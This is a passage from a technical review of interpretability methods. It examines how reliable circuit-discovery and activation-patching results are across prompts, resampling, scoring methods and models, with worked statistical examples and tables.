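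They also argue that an average should give less weight to prompts with small gaps. The ratio of means does this because it weights each prompt by its gap.

But the ratio of means can hide the problem that concerns Miller and colleagues. Suppose the gap is 2 logits on every prompt, and the circuit recovers 4 logits on half of them and 0 on the rest. The ratio of means is a perfect 1, although the circuit is wrong by 2 logits on every prompt. Averaging the absolute errors in logits and dividing by the average gap would give an error of 1 here, which reveals the problem, and would still keep prompts with small gaps from dominating the result.

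### Different templates use different circuits

Scores can also spread because the model processes some prompts differently from others. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which followed various templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within each group but almost none between the groups.

Circuits also varied by template on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M, but not always as clearly. For most of the greater-than templates, the circuits changed gradually between templates instead of forming separate groups. On IOI, the average unfaithfulness of GPT-2 small's circuits stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the model's total. These circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour very well, so the differences between them are harder to interpret.

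Wu and colleagues also exchanged the circuits of two subject–verb agreement prompts. The table gives the probability difference in each case.

| Clean prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, and their reported overlap implies that they shared about 164. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit reversed the sign on the teachers prompt, so the model favoured the opposite verb form.

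Wu and colleagues interpret the reversal as a push in the wrong direction, but whether they are right depends on the value of the corrupted run, which they don't report. If that value were −0.1, the transferred circuit would have a faithfulness score of −0.56, and their interpretation would be right. If it were −0.4, the score would be 0.34, meaning the circuit moved the output in the right direction but not far enough. The teachers prompt's own circuit would score much higher in both cases, at 0.78 and 0.91 respectively.

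*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested how common such failures are, using 136 pairs of task variants in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. A transfer failed if the other variant's circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the bootstrap estimate of noise. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

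The seven pairs where both transfers failed are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, it may do so because it contains most of the other. Even so, the loss can be large. In a task where the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what is in a particular box, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

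Rai, Geva and Yao also show that a high average score doesn't rule out several mechanisms within one circuit. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its edges were also in the addition circuit, the box-task circuit or both, which suggests that it combined two mechanisms.

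The corrupted baseline can't be the only reason for such differences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits without patching or corrupted prompts, by identifying from a single run the signals that cause each attention head to attend to a particular token. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fell into groups mainly by the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M depended on smaller changes in wording. The GPT-2 result is consistent with Miller and colleagues' finding that the IOI circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first.

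Wu and colleagues tested whether training a model to use few nonzero weights would make it rely on one circuit for all templates. They compared a sparse and a dense model with similar test losses on two programming tasks. The sparse model still used different circuits for different templates. On the first task, the average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one, and on the second it was 0.39 in both.

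But low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 circuits in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, and the sets of prompts used to find the circuits differed in how common their words were. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found only with one set also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges found with most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

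A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests did detect separate mechanisms in those models. They varied word frequency, not sentence templates, so their findings don't contradict the template results. But given their findings, the failed transfers are stronger evidence for different mechanisms than the low overlap between circuits is.

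The spread also depends on how finely the circuit is defined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits of attention heads and MLPs with circuits of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. Within most tasks, the circuits of heads and MLPs were highly consistent, and the neuron circuits were much less so. Two prompts can therefore rely on the same heads and MLPs but on different neurons or connections, so a score for a whole head may vary less between templates than a score for a circuit of specific edges.

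## Resampling studies: how stable averages and circuits are

Patching scores are averaged over one set of prompts, and another set would give somewhat different averages. For a simple mean, the standard error estimates how different they would be. A circuit is a list of edges rather than a number, so no such formula exists for it. Researchers instead redraw the prompts, repeat the whole search and compare the resulting circuits to see how much they depend on the prompts.

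### How much one edge's effect varies

Méloux and colleagues first tested single edges in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and greater-than tasks. For each prompt, they replaced one edge's clean activation with its corrupted one and recorded the change in the metric. They didn't divide this change by the clean–corrupted gap, so any spread in the results can't come from dividing by small gaps.

The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the effect has the opposite sign to the mean on about 2% of prompts.

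Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes two model runs per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small. Most searches therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the metric's sensitivity to small changes in each activation. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. When the two are equal, about 16% of normally distributed scores have the opposite sign to the mean.

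Méloux and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to noise from the approximation, but EAP's standard deviations were generally lower than the exact ones. The ratio rose because the means fell by a larger proportion. For example, exact effects might have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a ratio of 0.5, while the EAP scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a ratio of 1.5. If a table of gradient-based scores shows a standard deviation larger than the mean, this may therefore come from the approximation rather than the model.

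An average over enough prompts can be precise even when the individual scores vary widely, but the circuit chosen from such averages can still be unstable.

### How ranking turns small changes into different circuits

A search typically ranks the edges by the absolute value of their average scores and keeps the top few. Suppose it keeps three, and four candidates have true averages of 2.00 (A), 1.50 (B), 1.05 (C) and 1.00 (D), so the correct circuit is A, B and C.

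If each edge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, each average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. The difference between C and D is also 0.05, and its standard error is about 0.07 if the two errors are independent. D therefore ranks above C in about 24% of samples, or 36% if the standard deviation is 1.

When D replaces C, the old and new circuits share two of their four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. A change of a few hundredths in two averages can cause this. The search would need about 800 prompts for the difference between C and D to equal two standard errors if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 3,200 if it is 1.

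Swapping one edge for another lowers the Jaccard index less in a larger circuit. If two circuits of $k$ edges differ by one swap, their index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is 0.75 for 7 edges and 0.90 for 20. But many searches also delete selected edges that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit, so losing one edge can remove others.

### A hundred bootstrap datasets

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran EAP-IG on each to find a circuit. EAP-IG is a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In other experiments, they generated new datasets for the same task or paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits for the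 eight model–task combinations they list.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
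| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement because Méloux and colleagues considered its prompts too simple to paraphrase. For the five combinations with results in every column, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. GPT-2 small's perfect overlap on subject–verb agreement is not very informative because that circuit has only one edge.

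The bootstrap gives much less overlap than new datasets do, which is strange because it imitates drawing new prompts and should make an average vary about as much as new datasets of the same size would. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with new datasets.

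Sampling noise alone is unlikely to cause such a difference, so the two experiments probably also differed in the number or source of their prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a task's general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than its individual edges are to sampling noise. To test this, they would need to compare bootstrap samples and paraphrases of the same dataset, with the same number of prompts in each.

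They also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. Circuit size may partly explain this. With the same settings, the search found 20 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 7 in each Llama model, so each swapped edge lowers the Llama models' Jaccard index more.

A circuit search can return much the same edges on each resample and still miss most of what the model does. For both Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for subject–verb agreement overlapped more than those for the other tasks, but their answers differed from the full model's on 75% to 80% of prompts.

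### Changing the search on fixed data

Changing the search method can also change the circuit, even on the same prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues compared a version of EAP-IG that gradually shifts the model's input with one that gradually shifts its internal activations. The resulting circuits had 20 and 5 edges and, judging by the reported overlap, shared only one. Yet they disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 11% and 10%.

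For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit depended heavily on how scores were combined across prompts. Summing the scores gave the 16-edge circuit described earlier, which lay entirely inside the 28-edge one. Taking medians instead gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only 3 edges with the 28-edge one. A median is less sensitive to extreme prompts, but it can miss an edge that matters on fewer than half of the prompts. Sums and medians may therefore give different circuits partly because they measure different things.

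The Jaccard index can exaggerate such differences when circuits vary in size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one search returned 7 edges and another returned 448. Their Jaccard index was 0.016, even though the larger circuit must have contained all 7 edges of the smaller one (7/448 ≈ 0.016). Reporting the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one would show this overlap.

In their broadest test, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches didn't pick edges at random. But only four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most common, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. These results suggest that a small core of edges is stable and the others depend on the settings.

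### Why instability doesn't rule out a unique circuit

Méloux and colleagues measured instability, meaning that the result changes when the data or settings change. They point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. A circuit is non-identifiable if even unlimited data wouldn't be enough to distinguish it from other circuits that meet the same criteria.

In the example with edges A to D, the correct circuit is unique because C has a higher true average than D. The search is unstable only because 100 prompts are too few to measure the difference reliably.

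A search can also be completely stable when two circuits would explain the output equally well. In an OR gate, for example, it may always select the same branch because that branch's scores are slightly higher, and never find the circuit with the other branch.

For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters. This could mean that the model has several distinct circuits for the task, or just that a few edges lie close to the cut-off. Larger samples would help to distinguish these explanations, because more precise averages should make it clearer which side of the cut-off borderline edges fall on, while circuits that are equally good under the search's criteria would remain so.

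### The noise in a fixed circuit's score

A fixed circuit's faithfulness score depends on the test prompts. Rai and colleagues needed to know how much the score varies before they could decide whether a circuit found on one variant of a task had failed on another, so they calculated a noise floor for each variant in four steps.

1. They drew two bootstrap samples from the variant's 200 test prompts.
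2. They computed the circuit's faithfulness on each sample, using averages over the prompts before dividing.
3. They recorded the absolute difference between the two scores.
4. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences.

The median noise floor over 49 cases was 5.6 percentage points, so two such samples would usually give scores within 5.6 points of each other. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the floor is about 2.8 standard errors, so the typical standard error is about 2 points. The floors ranged from 1.3 points on an arithmetic variant to 21.9 on a variant of the objects-in-boxes task.

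These figures leave out one extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that list two objects in boxes identified by colour, where the floor was about 122 points. The model's accuracy on these prompts was 57%, not far above the 50% expected from picking one of the two objects at random. The full model's average logit difference was almost the same as the empty circuit's, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero.

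The circuit found on those prompts scored 0.57 on them, while one found on prompts with letters instead of colours scored 2.49. With a floor of 1.22, this difference of 1.92 is hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues excluded the comparison because no realistic shortfall could exceed the floor, so it would have counted as a successful transfer by default.

The noise floors also help judge the transfer failures described earlier. Rai and colleagues tested 272 transfers, two for each of the 136 pairs of variants. If none of the shortfalls were real, about 2.5% of them, or roughly seven, would still exceed their noise floors. Rai and colleagues found 100 that did. The true rate of false failures is probably lower than 2.5%, because both circuits in a comparison were tested on the same prompts, so much of the noise should cancel.

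Some individual results are still close to the floor. In one of the seven pairs where both transfers failed, Qwen's circuit for questions about the eighth object fell short by 5.9 points on questions about the fourth, compared with a floor of 5.3.

The floors also cover only noise from the test prompts. Each circuit came from a separate set of 600 prompts, and a different 600 might have produced a circuit with a different score. To include this uncertainty, researchers would have to redraw those prompts and repeat the search, as Méloux and colleagues did.

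Rai and colleagues measured how much a circuit's edges vary. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant's data had a Jaccard index of 0.58. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.026.

The 0.58 is a useful reference point for comparing variants. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.45 where neither did. An overlap of 0.55 is close to what two samples of the same prompts would produce, so it is not by itself evidence of different mechanisms.

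### Reducing the instability

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, and a better method can reduce it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues replace the scores in EAP-IG with conductance, the scoring method behind their single-prompt experiments. Both methods move the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ steps. For an activation with value $a^k$ at step $k$ and a metric $M$ with gradient $\partial M^k/\partial a$, the scores are

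$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M^k}{\partial a}$$

$$\text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M^k}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient, but conductance treats each step separately. The difference matters when most of an activation's change happens while the metric is insensitive to it.

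Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 0, and by 0.1 in the second, when the gradient is 4. EAP-IG gives 1.0 × 2 = 2.0. Conductance gives 0 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is the amount the metric gained through this activation.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a transformer, where later layers combine the branches in more complicated ways.

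The experiments compared conductance with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each of three tasks, four subsets of 1,000 prompts were drawn from about 10,000, with sentence templates kept separate, and a circuit was found in each subset. Four circuits give six pairs to compare. Across models, templates and circuit sizes, the conductance circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. The two methods' circuits were comparably faithful, so conductance didn't gain stability by repeatedly choosing irrelevant edges.

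Conductance can't remove the variation in the exact effects. If an edge matters more on some prompts than on others, only more prompts will make its average more precise. Using all 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would cut the standard errors by a factor of about 3.2.

*Beyond Patching* finds the circuit without using corrupted prompts. It starts with 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and calculates the gradient of the task's metric with respect to the model's weights. Averaging these gradients over the paraphrases reduces the part that depends on wording. If that part is independent between paraphrases, averaging over five reduces its standard deviation by about 55%.

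The method then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the gradients share, separately for the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size. A head ranks highly if it has a large share in these directions and the gradients in its layer are consistent across examples.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, as did EAP-IG's top ten. In the main tests on six tasks, corrupting the method's top-ranked heads reduced the model's performance about as quickly as corrupting those chosen by EAP or its variants. Two simpler rankings based on the same averaged gradients did worse, so averaging over paraphrases isn't enough by itself.

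These results show that the method finds important heads, but they are only indirect evidence of stability. A direct test would repeat the search with different examples and paraphrases and compare the rankings, as Wu and colleagues did with their four subsets. Averaging also assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for every paraphrase. If it doesn't, the result may be a blend of several circuits.

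### Similar under paraphrase, disjoint between templates

Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrased datasets gave circuits with an average overlap of about 0.80. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that prompts from two groups of templates gave circuits with almost no edges in common. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
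|---|---|---|
| Prompts behind each circuit | A whole dataset | One prompt |
| Tasks | IOI and greater-than | Subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than |
| Models | GPT-2 small and two Llama models | GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M |
| Scoring method | EAP-IG | Conductance |
| Difference between circuits' prompts | Paraphrased wording | Different templates, names or nouns |

The near-zero overlap was for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase, so the two main results don't directly contradict each other. But Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for IOI and greater-than also depended on the template, and both studies covered those tasks. The choice of task therefore can't fully explain why the results differ.

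Averaging over a dataset can also hide differences between prompts. If two datasets are each split evenly between templates X and Y, and the templates use entirely different edges, a circuit found on either dataset will tend to contain the strongest edges of both templates. The two circuits will then be similar, even though X and Y prompts share no edges. Rai and colleagues saw this kind of blending when they mixed addition with the box task.

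A paraphrase may also preserve whatever determines the circuit. Franco and colleagues found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small depends mainly on the order of the names, so rewording the sentence while keeping that order might have little effect.

Rai and colleagues' experiments on IOI variants fall between the two designs, since each circuit came from many prompts of a single variant. In GPT-2 small, circuits for variants that differed in name order or in active versus passive voice had overlaps of 0.47 to 0.79. Replacing the names with labels such as "Person X" gave an overlap of 0.30. Compared with the overlap of 0.58 for two halves of the same data, some wording changes had no visible effect and others had a large one.

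The missing experiment for subject–verb agreement is to find one circuit per template by averaging over many prompts, then compare the templates using the same scoring method and circuit size. Wu and colleagues report that circuits within a template are usually very similar, so averaging would probably not bring the two groups of templates much closer together. A dataset that mixed the groups could still produce a stable circuit, but only if the mixture stayed the same.

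## Comparisons across models: what a change of sign can show

Researchers often run the same patching experiment on several models, and a component or circuit can get a positive average score in one model and a negative one in another. Opposite signs are evidence of opposite roles only if the data show that each average is reliably above or below zero, and if the experiment measures the same thing in both models.

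### Two models with opposite signs

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers patch the same kind of component in models A and B and average the scores over 200 prompts per model.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.88 | |
| Standard error | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| 95% interval | 0.06 to 0.18 | −0.19 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.33 |

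The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the difference, the two standard errors combine as √(0.032² + 0.062²) = 0.070.

The interval for the difference excludes zero, which supports the claim that the score is lower in B than in A on prompts like these. A's score is positive, but B's true average could be zero or slightly positive, so the data don't support the claim that the component helps in A and hurts in B. If B's mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the researchers would need about 610 prompts before its interval excluded zero.

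The calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent. If both models were run on the same 200 prompts, it is better to subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and compute the interval from those differences. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the interval for the difference would narrow to about 0.08–0.30.

All of these intervals fail if a few extreme scores dominate the average. B's mean and standard deviation could come from one prompt that scores −12 and 199 prompts whose scores have a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.24. A new sample might contain no such extreme prompt, which would give a mean of about −0.01, or two of them, which would give about −0.13. A quick check is to recompute the mean without the most extreme score. Here the mean moves by 0.06, about one standard error, so the normal approximation behind the interval is unreliable. If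 the extreme scores come from gaps near zero, a larger sample may not help.

### One mechanism, two averages

Even if a larger sample confirms that B's score is negative, the component could still work the same way in both models. For example, it might score 0.3 on one kind of prompt and −0.2 on another in both A and B. If 64% of A's prompts and 26% of B's are of the first kind, the average scores are 0.12 for A and −0.07 for B.

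Filtering can create such differences even when researchers start from one data set, because many of them keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly. On the 586 test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports 464 correct answers for a Llama model, 349 for a Gemma model and 315 for a Qwen model. The Llama and Qwen models could have anywhere from 193 to 315 correctly answered questions in common. Filtering on the size of the gap has a similar effect. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), such a filter removed 27 of 256 prompt pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, and it would probably remove different pairs for another model. *PatchBench* (2026), which compares methods of editing activations, uses different prompts by design, because it tests each model on 50 prompts that the model had failed.

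Comparing models on identical prompts can still be unfair, because the models may differ in how well they do the task. Mueller and colleagues measured this for the four models in MIB. On IOI, the top prediction of Qwen-2.5 0.5B was the correct name on 99% of prompts, while Llama-3.1 8B's was correct on only 71%. When they compared only the names offered as choices, every model was right on essentially all prompts. Llama's lower accuracy therefore doesn't imply a small or negative logit difference, so accuracies can't be reported in place of gaps.

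A corruption can also work in one model and fail in another. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, replacing the labels A to D with random letters reduced Llama's accuracy from 93% to 86%, but Qwen's fell from 73% to 26%, about chance for four options. With the random-letter prompts as the corrupted baseline, Llama would usually favour a specific different answer in the corrupted run, while Qwen often wouldn't.

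Tokenisation can change the metric itself. Llama-3.1 encodes a number such as 91 as one token, while Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split it into digits, so Mueller and colleagues excluded those two models from their arithmetic circuit analysis. Suppose the clean answer is 91 and the corrupted answer is 98. Llama's logit difference compares the two numbers, but for a model that generates one digit at a time, the first token is 9 in both cases, so there is no logit difference to explain at that position.

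Finally, the sign may come from an approximation that works in only some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares activation patching with attribution patching, its gradient-based approximation, in two models that control robots from images and instructions. In one, π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for directional changes to the input, but activation patching gave a negative effect.

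### An effect found only in the larger model

Chain-of-thought prompting encourages a model to reason in steps before it answers. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested how this prompting affects Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared a prompt that included three worked examples with one that contained only the problem.

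They described the activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then took the 20 features that differed most between the runs with and without worked examples, copied them from the run with examples into the run without, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. This measure isn't divided by a gap, so small denominators can't affect it.

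In the larger model, most changes were positive. With one dictionary size, copying two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, the changes varied widely and included large drops, and copying more features made the average worse.

The two models share their training data and tokeniser, so those can't explain the change of sign, but other differences might. Chen and colleagues patched layer 2 in both models, which is a third of the way through the smaller model's 6 layers but a sixteenth of the way through the larger model's 32. They also trained separate autoencoders for each model and prompt format. They don't report how many problems either model solves. If the smaller model solves almost none, its run with worked examples may contain no successful reasoning to copy.

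It is also unclear what the patch transfers in the larger model. Copying randomly chosen features often worked better than copying those that differed most, and in one case the gain rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many features. But the patch may mainly carry information about the kind of text the model is processing. The worked examples also show how an answer should look, which could raise the right answer's probability without any reasoning.

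A table in the same paper resembles the invented one. It reports explanation scores, which measure how well a written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. These aren't patching scores, but the statistics work the same way. Each mean comes from 50 features, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | With worked examples | Problem only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 (0.125) | 0.016 (0.116) | 0.935 |
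| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 (0.147) | −0.013 (0.071) | 0.004 |

The only negative mean, −0.013, has a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.01, so the true mean may not be negative. The worked examples raise the mean by 0.069 in the larger model (p = 0.004) and by 0.002 in the smaller one (p = 0.935). Each p-value tests the effect within one model, so testing whether the models differ requires comparing the two effects. The difference between them is 0.067, with a 95% interval of about 0.00 to 0.13. The evidence that the effect depends on the model is therefore much weaker than it appears from the two p-values.

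### Layer profiles that differ by family

Patching one layer per model is risky if scores change quickly from layer to layer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured this rate of change in Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma-2 models and two Qwen3 models. They ran each model on four sets of reasoning questions, with and without a chain of thought. They then took the features that were active in both runs, removed them from the run without a chain of thought, and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

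In the Qwen3 models, this drop was large in most layers and fairly stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a researcher who patched only one layer could get a very different result by choosing the next one.

Comparing layers at the same relative depth doesn't solve the problem. On one of the data sets, the drop was smallest about 44% of the way through Qwen3-1.7B, but 23% of the way through Qwen3-8B. Although the two models belong to the same family, comparing them at either depth would match one model's weakest layers with ordinary layers in the other. Variation across layers can also change with model size. The standard deviation was 23% of the mean in Gemma-2-2B and 12% in Gemma-2-9B.

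Qianli Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value in any layer or the average over layers. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model's scores alternate between 0.2 and 0.5 across layers and another's stay at 0.4, the first has the higher maximum and the second has the higher average. Reporting the highest value also favours models with noisier measurements, because the highest of many noisy values is usually too high.

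Any difference between Llama and Qwen could also come from their feature dictionaries, since each family came with its own published set of autoencoders. Qianli Wang and colleagues varied the size and sparsity of the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and the results correlated above 0.8. This makes it less likely that the exact settings matter, but a test within one family can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how its dictionary was built. The set of questions also depended on the model, since the researchers kept only those on which it gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

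### A depth pattern that came from spaces

Agreement between models can also mislead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined apparent evidence that early layers specialise in mathematics. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by mixing each layer's output with 20% of its average output. They measured how much less accurately the model predicted the token three positions ahead, on GSM8K solutions and on Wikipedia text.

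For each third of the layers, they subtracted the loss on Wikipedia from the loss on GSM8K. They then subtracted the late layers' result from the early layers' result. This difference was positive in all five models they tested, which seems to show that the early layers matter more for mathematics.

In three of the models, Li and colleagues also separated the results by the type of token that the model had to predict.

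| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Spaces and other whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Whitespace excluded | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Token types weighted as in Wikipedia text | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the tokens to predict in GSM8K but less than 3% in the Wikipedia text. The effect on whitespace had little to do with mathematics. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in GSM8K, whatever the right token was. This raised their accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. So the positive value arose mainly because disturbing the late layers improved whitespace prediction.

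The total in the last row of the table changes sign between models, although the pattern across token types is similar. In all three models, whitespace has a large positive value and every other type of token has a value at or below zero. Gemma's total is positive because, under these weights, whitespace contributes +0.019 and the other types contribute −0.012. In the other two models, the negative contributions are larger than the positive one.

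The pattern also appeared in other pairs of texts. Li and colleagues devised a way to rate the risk of this problem from the tokeniser alone. For the five pairs they rated at medium or high risk, the overall value was positive in 14 of 15 cases, and all 14 became negative when they excluded whitespace.

A different analysis of the same predictions revealed the problem. Repeating the original experiment in more models would not have revealed it, because the mixture of tokens varies little between models.

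### Negative scores behind positive entries in MIB

MIB's tables of circuit scores contain no negative entries, but some entries imply negative faithfulness. Each performance entry is the area under the faithfulness curve, which runs from circuits with 0.1% of the model's edges to the full model, which scores 1. If every smaller circuit scores 0, including the one with half the edges, the line from that circuit to the full model still encloses an area of 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. An area of 0.25 therefore means that the smaller circuits recover nothing on average, and a lower area means that some of them have negative scores.

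Random circuits have areas between 0.25 and 0.32, which is consistent with this reading. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), which uses the same measure, also reports an area of 0.25 for randomly matched components.

One row of MIB's results gives the areas on IOI for information flow routes. This method uses no patching and selects an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. Subtracting 0.25 from the area and dividing the result by 0.75 gives the average score of the circuits with up to half of the edges, weighted towards the larger circuits.

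| Model | Area for this method | Area for random circuits | Implied average score of smaller circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.21 |

The table is weak evidence that the method gets worse as models grow and eventually selects circuits that favour the wrong answer, because it has only one model per size, each from a different family. Four unrelated values would fall into size order, in one direction or the other, one time in 12. The trend also doesn't recur on multiple-choice questions, where the areas were 0.40 for Qwen, 0.38 for Gemma and 0.52 for Llama. Llama's result in the table is probably not an accident of the test prompts, since the area was 0.11 on a separate set with different names.

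The negative value is specific to this combination of model, task and method. On IOI in Llama, circuits from a gradient-based method had an area of 2.08, and on arithmetic in Llama, information flow routes reached 0.89. One possible cause is that information flow routes can't distinguish edges that support the right answer from edges that suppress it, so the circuits may contain too many suppressing edges. Mueller and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

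Even the positive entries are hard to compare between models. Mueller and colleagues note that each faithfulness value is on a scale with its own upper and lower limits, so their leaderboard compresses all values into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging them. Their other summary, the area between the curve and 1, penalises scores above and below 1 equally. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) rejects this measure on the grounds that it penalises methods that correctly identify components with negative contributions. Whether it does so depends on how the circuit uses those components, since leaving them out can push the score above 1. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by selecting components for this measure by the size of their effect, regardless of sign.

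### Prompts or models as the unit

The studies so far mostly support claims about the models they tested. Those claims rest on a sample of prompts, so adding prompts makes them more precise. A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, and adding prompts can't make up for testing too few models.

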